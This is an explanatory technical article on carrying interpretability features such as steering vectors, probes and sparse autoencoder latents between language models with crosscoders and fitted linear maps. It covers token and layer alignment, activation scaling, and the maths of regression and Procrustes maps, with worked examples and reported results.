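# Translating features between language models with crosscoders and learned linear maps

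## What is a feature, and why can it not simply be copied between language models?

A language model computes with long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such models, often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. For example, shifting the numbers one way makes the model treat a text as more French, and shifting them the other way makes it treat the text as less French. Translating a feature means taking a direction from one model, the source, and finding the direction that plays the same role in another, the target. One motive is to save computation. Finding and labelling directions takes a lot of it, and Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) point out in *SharedSAE* that researchers currently repeat the work for every model. The other motive is scientific. If a French direction still works in a second model after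 a simple conversion, the two models are probably alike in some respect, though researchers disagree about which.

### The residual stream

The language models discussed here are transformers, as most current ones are. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, where whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless some layer deletes it.

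An activation is the value of the stream at one layer and one token. It is a list of numbers whose length, called the model's width, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so each token has 4,096 numbers at every layer. Some parts of a transformer also move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at the last token of a sentence can reflect the whole sentence. This makes it a sensible place to look for a property like "the text is in French".

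### Concepts as directions

Nearly all work on transfer assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out that people mean different things by this claim, using English and French as one example. Some mean that the step from "He is the" to "Il est le" points in the same direction as the step between other English–French pairs. Some mean that a weighted sum of the activation's entries predicts whether the output will be French. Others mean that adding a fixed vector to the activation switches the output from English to French without changing other concepts.

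The linear representation hypothesis holds only approximately. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, cite the example of the days of the week, which some models represent as a circle that no single direction can capture. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues that steering can work without perfect linearity, as long as there are places in the model where adding a vector has a predictable effect.

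A steering vector is a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) obtains one by taking a pair of prompts with opposite properties, such as love and hate, and subtracting one activation from the other. A single pair gives a noisy vector, so *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) uses hundreds of pairs. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) made steering vectors for languages from 100 paired passages per language in EuroParl, a corpus of European Parliament proceedings. They subtracted the mean activation on the English tokens from the mean on the other language's tokens. They then moved the model's activations along that direction until their position along it was typical of text in the other language, and counted how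 often the model answered in that language without being asked to.

A probe is a direction $w$ for detecting a concept, such as French. Its score for an activation $h$ is $w^\top h$, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and a high score indicates French.

The steering vector and the probe for French can be different vectors. Suppose a model adds $(1,0)$ to the stream for French and $(1,1)$ for formal style. The probe $(1,0)$ scores both an informal French text and a formal English text at 1. The probe $(1,-1)$ scores the French text at 1 and the English text at 0, because it is orthogonal to the direction for formality. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes the same point with "cat" and "happy". In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared probing and steering directions in three chat models from different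 families. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), steering favoured a direction closer to the plain difference between class means than probing did.

Steering vectors and probes both need somebody to name the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. The reason for building one is superposition: a model can represent more features than its stream has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, so the individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything on their own. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary much larger than the model's width. Each dictionary entry, or latent, has two directions of its own:

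- The encoder direction detects. Its dot product with the activation, after an offset and with low values cut to zero, gives the latent's strength $f_i$.
- The decoder direction $d_i$ writes. The reconstruction of the activation is the sum of all the $f_i d_i$, plus an offset.

Training pushes the reconstruction towards the original while keeping the number of active latents small. A person or, more usually now, another language model then reads the texts on which a latent is active and labels the latent. A latent that is active almost only on French text gets the label "French".

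### Why a copied direction fails

A French direction from model A often cannot be added to the activations of model B because the two have different widths, such as 1,280 and 4,096 numbers. Equal widths do not help much, because the axes of each model's residual stream are arbitrary.

For example, suppose model A has a width of two, where the first number in each activation tracks the language of the text and the second tracks its tense. Model B is a copy of A with its activation space rotated by 90 degrees, so that every activation $(x, y)$ becomes $(-y, x)$.

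| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation, French text | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Average activation, English text | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| French minus English | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |

The two models behave identically. If $R$ is the rotation and a layer of A multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, the same layer of B multiplies the rotated activation $Rh$ by $WR^{-1}$ and gets $WR^{-1}Rh = Wh$. B rotates the layer's output before adding it back to the stream.

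Copying A's French steering vector, $(2,0)$, into B moves an English text from $(-1,-1)$ to $(1,-1)$. In A's coordinates, that is a move from $(-1,1)$ to $(-1,-1)$, so the vector changes the tense and leaves the text in English. A's probe, $(1,0)$, also fails, because in B it scores French and English texts alike at −1. Both vectors work again if they are rotated along with everything else, to $(0,2)$ and $(0,1)$. Comparing the two French vectors directly doesn't help either, because $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ have a cosine similarity of zero even though they are the same feature in what is functionally the same model. Yao, Li and Liu hold that a quantity which changes when a model is rewritten without changing its function is a property of how the model is written down, not of the model itself.

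Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this rotation on a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. They first replaced the model's normalization step with RMSNorm, a variant that treats all directions alike, and then multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that touches the residual stream. The prediction loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed only slightly, by much less than it changes when one retrains the model from another random start. *ARO* (2026) notes that the symmetry is exact with RMSNorm. Park and colleagues show that at the final step, where activations become word probabilities, one can also stretch or shear the activations without changing any probability, as long as the word vectors get a compensating change.

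Trained models do show some preference for particular axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found 20 to 60 coordinates per layer with extreme values and tentatively attributed them to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each coordinate separately. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) likewise describes a stream with no preferred axes before training and a partial preference afterwards. This does not seem to make copying possible. Adam treats all coordinates by the same rule, so which ones become special should depend on chance at the start of training, and there is no reason for coordinate 300 of one model to match coordinate 300 of another.

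Models also differ in the scale of their activations. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance per coordinate within a class of texts is about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B-it. A change to the activations large enough to steer the LLaMA model would barely affect Gemma. When two models are very different, it may also be unclear which layer of one corresponds to which layer of the other.

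Each model family also has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *FedMKT* (2024) gives the example of "utilize", which LLaMA-2 splits into "util" and "ize" but BLOOM keeps whole. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) describe "1989", which is a single token in one model and "198" followed by "9" in another. At "198" the second model has not yet processed the last digit, so its activation there has no exact counterpart in the first model.

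Most of these obstacles disappear when B is a fine-tuned version of A, meaning A after a little more training. The two models then have the same width, usually the same tokenizer, and axes that started out the same. Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a base model mostly transfer to its fine-tuned variants without changes.

### Two ways to connect the spaces

Researchers dealt with arbitrary axes long before anyone wanted to move a steering vector. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces this history in its background section. Laakso and Cottrell avoided the axes by describing each network through the distances between its representations of different inputs. (In the table above, French and English are 2 apart in both models.) From 2015 on, others tried stitching, which feeds one network's activations through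 a translation layer into the later layers of a second network and checks whether the combination still works. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA, a similarity score that stays the same under linear transformations of either network. All of these methods compare entire representations, so even a close match doesn't identify which direction in B represents French.

Other work compared individual parts of networks. Li and colleagues looked for neurons with similar behaviour in different networks, Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in several vision models, and more recently researchers have paired SAE latents that are active on the same tokens. Ognev and colleagues note that pairing latents after the SAEs are trained requires a shared tokenizer and finds partners for only a minority of latents, and that two SAEs can learn different dictionaries even from the same data.

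The first of the two current methods grew out of stitching. It runs both models on the same ordinary text, collects their activations in pairs, and fits a linear map that predicts B's activation from A's. The text doesn't need to be labeled as French or English. The fitted map can carry any direction from A to B, although it applies differently to steering vectors and probes. Chen and colleagues moved SAEs, probes and their language vectors between smaller and larger models of the same family, which share a tokenizer. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses affine maps (a matrix plus an offset) to steer large models with vectors from small ones. Sometimes a rotation alone works fairly well, as in the toy example. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation on some concepts that two models share, then uses it to carry steering vectors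 for concepts left out of the fit.

The other method, called a crosscoder, trains one dictionary on both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and their colleagues at Anthropic proposed it in October 2024, in a note they asked readers to treat like results from a lab meeting. A crosscoder has one list of latents, and each latent has a separate decoder direction for each model. A French latent therefore has a French direction in A and another in B, so no conversion is needed. Lindsey and colleagues count a feature as the same in both models if it is active on the same data points, so its two directions may be very different. A latent can also have a long decoder vector in one model and one near zero in the other, so researchers use crosscoders for model diffing, which looks for what one model represents and another lacks. A linear map doesn't produce a list of latents and can only convert a direction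 that researchers already have.

### What a match could mean

Suppose that the French direction crosses over and works in B. At least three different claims might follow, and they need different evidence.

The weakest kind of match is representational, meaning that one can read "the text is in French" from both models along directions that a simple map connects. One can test this by mapping A's probe into B and checking whether it separates French from English texts that were not used to fit it. If the mapped probe scores at chance while B's own probe does well, the map has not connected the two French directions. Success is less conclusive, because a probe can rely on a correlated property. In Park and colleagues' example, the French texts in a collection are disproportionately about men, so a probe trained on that collection may partly detect men, in both models.

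A causal match requires that changes along the matched directions alter both models' behaviour in the same way. To test this here, one adds the carried vector to B's activations on English prompts and counts the French answers. One then compares the result with that of B's native direction, the French vector computed from B itself, and uses a random vector as the lower baseline. A large enough change in almost any direction will affect the output somehow, so to control for side effects, Sadeghi and Becker measure how far each vector shifts the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences and compare vectors only at the same shift.

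A mechanistic match is a much stronger claim, because it means both models compute and use the concept by the same steps. For example, A might recognize French by short words such as "le" and "est", while B relies on accented letters, and each might write the result into the residual stream along one direction. Probes would transfer between them, and steering vectors could too, since steering skips the step where the models differ. Finding the difference would require tracing which components write the French direction in each model, disabling them, and checking whether the same kinds of text are no longer recognized as French. The later components that use the direction would need the same test. Transfer experiments do not usually go that far. Sadeghi and Becker describe theirs as a test of what a direction does in the target, which leaves open whether the two representations are identical.

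## How are the activations of two models paired?

A linear map and a crosscoder both learn from pairs of activations, one from model A and one from model B. The two activations should come from the same point in the same text and from comparable stages of processing. If the pairing is off by a word, the map learns to predict B's activation from A's activation at the previous word. Researchers have to decide which tokens and layers correspond, how to put the two models' activations on a common scale, and which text to run through both models.

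### Matching tokens

If both models use the same tokenizer, token 57 in A corresponds to token 57 in B. Chen and colleagues paired models that share a tokenizer and ran each pair on the same 180,000 samples from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

If the tokenizers differ, the easiest solution is to take one activation per text, at the last token. Both models have processed every character by then, so it doesn't matter how they split the text. Sadeghi and Becker do this, and Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) do the same for each prompt in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. But even a long text then yields only one pair per layer, so Sudakov and colleagues got only about a thousand pairs per layer from about a thousand conversations.

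In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken match short windows of tokens, which gives them many pairs per text and 100 million in total. Their algorithm steps through both token sequences together, skipping whitespace and special tokens (markers that carry no text, such as the one that opens a document). If the next token in A and the next token in B decode to the same text, their activations form a pair. Otherwise, the algorithm adds one token at a time to whichever window has the shorter text until both windows contain the same text, then pairs the activations at the last token of each window.

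Suppose A cuts "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", while B cuts it into "unbel" and "ievable".

| Comparison | Window in A | Window in B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | un | unbel | A's text is shorter, so A's window grows |
| 2 | un + believ | unbel | B's text is shorter, so B's window grows |
| 3 | un + believ | unbel + ievable | A's text is shorter, so A's window grows |
| 4 | un + believ + able | unbel + ievable | The texts match |

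The pair is A's activation at "able" and B's activation at "ievable". The algorithm ends each window at the first token boundary that both models share, so windows are as short as the tokenizers allow. If B had split the word into "un" and "believable", the two "un" tokens would have formed their own pair.

Three of the five activations in the example, at "un", "believ" and "unbel", are not paired. Jiralerspong and Bricken take the last token because the model's attention can carry information forward from the earlier ones, and they hope that the last activation captures the whole window. That seems reasonable for the meaning of the word, but less so for anything the model represents only in the middle of a word. At "un", for example, A's activation may encode several guesses about how the word will continue, which are no longer useful at "able". The pairs used to train a map or crosscoder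 would not include such activations, yet researchers often add a steering vector at every token the model generates, including tokens in the middle of words. Features that track the current token also match badly, because A's activation for "able" is paired with B's activation for a different token.

The matching rarely fails. The algorithm aligned 992 of 1,000 sample texts for the pair Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 991 for GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. It never goes back to revise a window, so when it cannot close one, it discards the rest of the text. Fourteen of the 17 failures occurred in chat transcripts, mostly because of curly quotation marks, emoji and other unusual characters.

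Ognev and colleagues extended the procedure to four models at once, to train one dictionary shared by all four. The window with the shortest text grows until all four windows contain the same text, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. No window may exceed 16 tokens in any model. Of the 4 million windows, 93.0% consisted of a single token in every model. The aligned positions make up 91% to 93% of each model's tokens. Judging by the average window lengths they report, about 4.5% to 7% of the tokens were lost inside longer windows, and most of the other unaligned tokens were special tokens and whitespace.

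Only 9 of about 11,500 chunks of text hit the limit of 16. Seven contained Khmer, Hebrew or Lao, where some tokenizers split a single character into several pieces that can't be matched until the character is complete. The other two contained 17-digit identifiers, which Qwen3 and Gemma split into single digits. All the chunks came from English-language web pages, and the losses are probably larger in languages that tokenizers split more finely.

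### Matching layers

To match layers, Chen and colleagues picked a layer of the smaller model and used the similarity score SVCCA to find the most similar layer of the larger one. SVCCA first reduces each set of activations to its main directions of variation. It then finds pairs of directions, one in A and one in B, along which the two models' activations are most correlated across tokens, and averages those correlations. A higher average means the layers are more similar. This takes little compute, and it roughly measures the linear relationship that a linear map will later use.

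The matched layers were not always at the same relative depth. For GPT-2, the search matched the activations entering layer 6 of 12 in the small model with those entering layer 10 of 24 in the medium model. For the small Pythia models, it matched layer 3 of 6 with layer 4 of 12. Two layers with a high average correlation may still match poorly for a particular concept, such as French, because that concept may be a small part of what the layers have in common.

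Sadeghi and Becker fixed the depth in advance instead of searching for it. They chose about 0.44 of the way through each model, which is layer 14 of 32 in their LLaMA and Qwen models and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. They then tested probes at ten depths, measuring the chance that a probe scores a text with the concept higher than a text without it. Averaged over their three concepts, this chance at the chosen layer was within 0.004 of its value at the best layer in every model. These results support 0.44 as a good depth for reading these concepts within each model, but they do not test whether layer 14 of LLaMA is the best partner for layer 21 of Gemma.

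Jiralerspong and Bricken used middle layers, such as layer 16 of the DeepSeek model and layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B. Ognev and colleagues used much later layers, at about 85% of depth, and call the depth a free parameter that they fixed once and did not tune. When they repeated an earlier version of the experiment at mid depth, the dictionary's description of one model's activation explained 0.652 of the variance in the other models' activations on average, compared with 0.602 at the late layers.

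All of these methods give each layer exactly one partner. Sudakov and colleagues instead learn which layers correspond. Their method, MATCHA, builds each target layer's activation in two steps:

- It assigns every source layer a weight for that target layer, with the weights adding up to 1, and averages the source activations accordingly. The weights depend on the prompt.
- It converts the average into the target's space with one projection, which all layers share, followed by a small nonlinear network.

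MATCHA was trained on all 42 ordered pairs of seven models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the learned weights, early target layers draw on early source layers and late on late, with each target layer drawing on a band of neighbouring source layers. On one nearest-neighbour retrieval score, for models of similar size, MATCHA reached 0.833. The same network scored 0.727 with layers matched by relative depth and 0.544 with fixed weights based on a similarity measure, so spreading the weight over several layers does not help by itself. Restricting MATCHA to one source layer per target layer made every retrieval score worse.

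This doesn't necessarily mean that the target's layer 10 does the same work as the source's layers 8 to 13. Neighbouring layers hold much the same content, so an average over several of them may predict better simply because it is less noisy. The nonlinear network is more flexible, but no single matrix then converts a direction from one model to the other, so Sudakov and colleagues transfer probes and steering vectors by mapping whole activations into the space where the direction already exists.

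A crosscoder can include many layers, so there is no need to choose one. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size. Each latent had 30 decoder vectors, one for each combination of model and layer, and the vectors' lengths show where the latent is present. The researchers summarized these lengths with nonnegative matrix factorization, which approximated each latent's 30 lengths as a sum of four basic profiles with weights that cannot be negative. Roughly, one profile covered the early layers of all three models, another the later layers of all three, a third the middle layers of the smallest model, and the fourth the middle layers of the two larger models.

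Lindsey and colleagues suggest that qualitatively new representations emerge in the middle layers as models grow. They call the analysis very preliminary and had not yet examined the latents responsible for the split. A factorization with a different number of profiles might also group the layers differently. If the result holds, pairing the middle layers of a small model with those of a much larger one could be a problem, because the two models would have the least in common there.

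### Bringing activations to a common scale

Training a crosscoder minimizes the sum of both models' squared reconstruction errors, so the model with larger activations can dominate the loss. With the variances that Sadeghi and Becker measured in LLaMA and Gemma, failing to reconstruct 1% of Gemma's variance would add at least 40 per coordinate to the loss, while failing to reconstruct LLaMA at all would add about 0.01. Training on the raw activations would therefore do almost nothing to make the crosscoder represent LLaMA.

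Jiralerspong and Bricken multiply each model's activations by a constant so that their median length becomes $\sqrt{(d_1+d_2)/2}$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two widths. For widths of 4,096 and 2,880, that length is about 59, which makes a typical coordinate about 1 in size. Multiplying by a constant does not change the activations' directions. They use the median because a few activations are very long. In Qwen, these can be ten times the median length, especially at the first token. Jiralerspong and Bricken exclude any activation longer than twice the median from the training loss. Lindsey and colleagues normalize each layer separately because layers within one model also differ in scale.

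Rescaling the inputs does not always balance the models' influence on which latents are active. Ognev and colleagues used four models whose typical activation lengths differ by three orders of magnitude. The models jointly select the active latents at each token, and with raw activations, Gemma had 93% of the influence on that choice. After they rescaled each model's inputs, Gemma's share dropped to 7% and Llama's rose to 40%. The shares became nearly equal only when they normalized each model's scores for the latents directly.

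Scale matters less for a linear map from A to B, because the matrix can absorb any constant factor. Chen and colleagues fitted their map on raw activations. However, the map and the dictionary it transfers must use the same normalization convention. Existing SAEs for GPT-2 expected activations normalized differently, which made them harder to transfer, so Chen and colleagues trained their own.

### Choosing the text

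The paired text determines which parts of the two activation spaces the map or dictionary can learn. If the sample contains no Greek text, activations hardly vary along the Greek direction, so the data provide little evidence about where that direction should map in the other model.

Results from Chen and colleagues fit this explanation. They moved language vectors from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B with a map fitted on OpenWebText, which is mostly English. The German vector led the larger model to answer in German 83% of the time, close to the 85% of its native vector. The Greek vector led it to answer in Greek only 4% of the time, compared with 87% for the native one, even though the same vector worked 85% of the time in the smaller model. Vectors for languages that were more frequent in OpenWebText transferred better. This is only a correlation, and both models probably also learned the more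 frequent languages better.

Ognev and colleagues used only English educational web pages and limit their claims to English. Their measures of agreement between models barely changed on Wikipedia text that the dictionary was not trained on, although Wikipedia is fairly similar to educational web pages.

Web pages leave out the conversations that assistant models are mainly used for, so Jiralerspong and Bricken drew half of their text from web pages and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real conversations with chatbots. Their algorithm skips special tokens, as do the procedures of Chen and colleagues and of Ognev and colleagues, so chat transcripts add the topics and style of conversation but not the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

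Leaving chat markers out of the map's training data may weaken steering. When Chen and colleagues moved vectors for following formatting instructions between the chat versions of the two Gemma models, the results were much weaker than for languages. They had computed these vectors at the last token of the prompt, after several chat markers, and they conjecture that the map failed to reconstruct the models' activations at those markers because it had not been trained on them. They also note that some instructions had only about ten pairs of examples, so the vectors were probably noisy before the transfer.

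## How is a linear map fitted, and how does each kind of direction pass through it?

With paired activations in hand, connecting two models becomes a regression problem. The aim is to find a matrix $M$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b$$

for every pair. $M$ has one row for each coordinate of B's activations and one column for each of A's, so a map from Gemma-2-2B (width 2,304) to Gemma-2-9B (width 3,584) has about 8.3 million entries. The offset accounts for the difference between the two models' average activations.

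A linear map $M$ from model A to model B can be accurate only if the two models arrange their features in compatible ways. Suppose both models represent the same features with the same strengths, and each activation is a sum of feature directions weighted by those strengths. $M$ must then send each feature's direction in A to the same feature's direction in B. Under superposition there are many more features than dimensions, so the directions are linearly dependent. If A's direction for one feature equals the sum of two others, the same must hold in B, or no linear map can send all three to their counterparts. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* proposes that models trained on similar data all use projections of one universal set of feature directions, which would explain why linear maps work as well as they do.

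### Least squares and ridge regression

The simplest method is to choose the $M$ and $b$ that minimize the average squared prediction error. This has an exact solution. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average activations, $C_{AA}$ the covariance matrix of A's activations (how each pair of A's coordinates varies together), and $C_{BA}$ the matrix of covariances between B's coordinates and A's. Then

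$$M = C_{BA}\,C_{AA}^{-1}, \qquad b = \mu_B - M\mu_A.$$

If both models had a width of one, $M$ would be the slope of an ordinary regression line.

The inverse of $C_{AA}$ exists only if A's activations vary in every direction, which requires more pairs than A has coordinates. Ridge regression removes this requirement by adding a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared entries of $M$. The solution becomes $M = C_{BA}(C_{AA} + \lambda I)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty mostly shrinks $M$ along directions in which A's activations barely vary, where the data do little to determine $M$. Sadeghi and Becker use ridge regression, which suits their setup because they take only one activation per text. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* uses far more data, 10 million tokens, and fits its maps by gradient descent. One run took about 200 minutes on a single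 computing node.

Both kinds of regression shrink their predictions towards the average. If each model has a single activation dimension and the two activations have correlation $r$, the slope from A to B multiplied by the slope from B to A equals $r^2$, not 1. At a correlation of 0.8, an activation mapped to B and back ends up 64% as far from the average as it started. So the reverse map, which researchers fit by swapping the two models' roles in the regression, does not undo the forward map.

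When activations have many dimensions, the shrinkage also varies by direction. $M$ mostly preserves the parts of A's activation that predict B well and shrinks the parts that predict it poorly. It therefore changes both the direction and the length of a steering vector that has components of both kinds, and rescaling the vector afterwards corrects only the length.

### Allowing only rotations

Orthogonal Procrustes analysis restricts $M$ to rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. Because the length of $h_A$ stays fixed, minimizing the squared error is equivalent to maximizing the total dot product between A's rotated activations and their partners in B. The solution uses the singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation. If $C_{BA} = P S Q^\top$ is the decomposition, the best rotation is $R = PQ^\top$,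 which is $C_{BA}$ without the stretch.

A rotation cannot correct a difference in scale, and it requires both models' activations to have the same width. Before fitting the rotation, Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, pads the narrower activations with zeros and rescales every coordinate to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The method then undoes the rescaling on B's side, so the complete map is not quite a rotation.

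Maiorca compared several ways of fitting the map. In each test, a classifier trained on the output of one pretrained network received the converted output of another. The table shows the accuracy on three text datasets, averaged over many pairs of networks.

| Dataset | Classifier on its own network | No conversion | Affine map, gradient descent | Matrix without offset, exact least squares | Procrustes |
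|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (question types) | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| DBpedia (entity types) | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The rotation does about as well as the much more flexible affine map. Differences of a few hundredths mean little, since results vary a lot between pairs of networks. Exact least squares does worst of the three, probably because Maiorca fitted each map on only about as many pairs as there were coordinates. With so few pairs, an unrestricted matrix can fit the training noise almost perfectly. When Maiorca scaled whole vectors to length 1 instead of rescaling each coordinate, its accuracy on TREC fell to 0.44, while the affine map stayed at 0.82.

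It's unclear how much of this carries over to steering. A classifier for a few question types needs only the coarse arrangement of the activations, and a rotation could match that arrangement while misplacing finer features.

### Training both maps together

Chen and colleagues train the upward map, from the smaller model A to the larger model B, and the downward map together. Write the downward map as $h_A \approx N h_B + n$. With $\mathcal{T}_\uparrow(h) = Mh + b$, $\mathcal{T}_\downarrow(h) = Nh + n$ and MSE for the mean squared error, the loss for one pair is

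$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} ={}& \text{MSE}(\mathcal{T}_\uparrow(h_A),\, h_B) + \text{MSE}(\mathcal{T}_\downarrow(h_B),\, h_A)\\ &+ \alpha\,\text{MSE}(\mathcal{T}_\downarrow(\mathcal{T}_\uparrow(h_A)),\, h_A) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}(\mathcal{T}_\uparrow(\mathcal{T}_\downarrow(h_B)),\, h_B).\end{aligned}$$

The first line measures each map's error in predicting the other model's activation. The second line penalizes the maps when they fail to undo each other, starting from either model. This penalty counteracts the shrinkage that separate regressions produce. Chen and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ and chose 1. They report that the penalty made the stitched models more accurate.

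The maps are trained with a squared-error loss that does not depend on the models' predictions. Training directly on next-token prediction would require computing gradients through the later layers of both models, and Chen and colleagues found the squared error good enough. They estimate that once the activations are stored, fitting the pair of maps takes about $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ arithmetic operations, roughly 1% of what it takes to train an SAE on Pythia-160M.

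### How well the stitched models predict text

To test the maps, Chen and colleagues stitched each pair of models together and measured how well the combination predicts text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token, so lower is better. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens of GPT-2 or Pythia would give a loss of about 10.8. The percentages compare each stitched model's loss with that of the model supplying its later layers.

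| | Pythia 70M and 160M | GPT-2 small and medium | Gemma-2 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Large model alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Small, then large | 3.99 (+27%) | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.28 (+39%) |
| Large, then small | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |
| Small to large and back to small | 3.62 (under +1%) | 3.07 (under +1%) | 2.53 (under +1%) |
| Large to small and back to large | 3.29 (+4.7%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

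Chen and colleagues describe the predictions as close to those of the original models, which seems generous for two of the three pairs, Pythia and Gemma. In both, the stitched model predicts text worse than the small model does alone, while in GPT-2 the two are about equal. In Gemma, going up raises the loss by 0.92, so the typical probability of the correct token drops to about 40% of what the large model gives it. All of these losses are still far below those of guessing, so the maps carry a lot of usable information.

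The return trips increase the loss much less, but they are weaker evidence that the models share features. On a trip from the small model A to the large model B and back, the activation only passes through two matrices, and B's layers never run. A small increase in loss shows that the maps undo each other, as the training required. The increase would be just as small if the upward map put A's activations in an arbitrary part of B's space, as long as the downward map could recover them from there.

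### Steering vectors go forward, probes go through the reverse map

A steering vector $\delta$ is a displacement, meaning the difference between an activation before and after steering. To find its counterpart in B, convert both activations and subtract:

$$\big(M(h_A + \delta) + b\big) - \big(M h_A + b\big) = M\delta.$$

The offset cancels, so the steering vector for B is $M\delta$.

A probe $w$ needs $h_A$ to compute its score, but in B only $h_B$ is available, so one has to convert it back into A's space with the reverse map first:

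$$w^\top (N h_B + n) = (N^\top w)^\top h_B + w^\top n.$$

The probe for B is therefore $N^\top w$, the source probe multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map. The constant $w^\top n$ adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect which of two texts scores higher, but it matters if the probe has a fixed threshold.

The forward matrix $M$ can map probes only from B to A. Sadeghi and Becker call the two rules the steering law and the probe law. They fit each map separately, while Chen and colleagues apply the same rules to jointly trained maps.

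A small example shows how the results differ. Suppose A has width two, with French along $(1,0)$ and formal style along $(0,1)$, and B has width three. $M$ sends $(1,0)$ to $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(1,1,0)$, and both offsets are zero. The reverse map sends $(x,y,z)$ to $(x-y,\,y)$. Other matrices also undo $M$, but this one has the smallest entries. It gives the third coordinate zero weight because that coordinate is always zero in $M$'s output.

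In A, the vector $(1,0)$ works as both the steering vector and the probe for French. When mapped into B, the steering vector becomes $(1,0,0)$ and the probe becomes $(1,-1,0)$. The table shows what happens if we use the mapped steering vector as a probe in B.

| Text | Activation in A | Activation in B | Score with (1, −1, 0) | Score with (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal English | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
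| Informal French | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Formal English | (0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Formal French | (1, 1) | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 |

French and formal style overlap in B, as in the earlier probe example, so a probe along $(1,0,0)$ can't distinguish formal English from informal French. The opposite mistake is to steer B with $(1,-1,0)$. This is equivalent to adding $(2,-1)$ in A, so it pushes the text twice as far toward French as intended and also makes it less formal.

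When the reverse map $N$ exactly undoes the forward map $M$, $NM = I$, so $(N^\top w)^\top (M\delta) = w^\top \delta$. The carried steering vector then changes the carried probe's score in B by the same amount as the original steering vector changes the original probe's score in A. For a pure rotation, the reverse map is the transpose, so $N^\top = M$ and both laws carry a given direction to the same vector. Sadeghi and Becker use a Procrustes map as a control for this reason.

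The mapped vector still needs a suitable strength in B. Chen and colleagues scale it to length 1 and then recompute the strength from B's own activations on text in the target language, so their test of language steering transfers only the vector's direction. Sadeghi and Becker also scale the vector to length 1, but they set its strength in proportion to the length of the activation they add it to.

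### What happens if the offset stays in

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* writes the mapped steering vector as $Av + p$, where $A$ is the map's matrix and $p$ is its offset. The paper's steering vectors are differences between averages, so the offset should cancel, but neither the main text nor the appendices mention leaving it out in the experiments.

If the offset stays in, it pulls every carried vector towards the same direction. With an offset of $(0,0,3)$ added to the map in the example, the French vector becomes $(1,0,3)$, whose cosine similarity with the correct direction is only 0.32. The vector for formal style becomes $(1,1,3)$, and its cosine similarity with the French vector rises from 0.71 to 0.95. The vector for less French, $(-1,0)$, becomes $(-1,0,3)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the carried French vector. The paper's steering procedure then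 scales vectors to length 1, but this doesn't change their directions, so the offset's effect remains.

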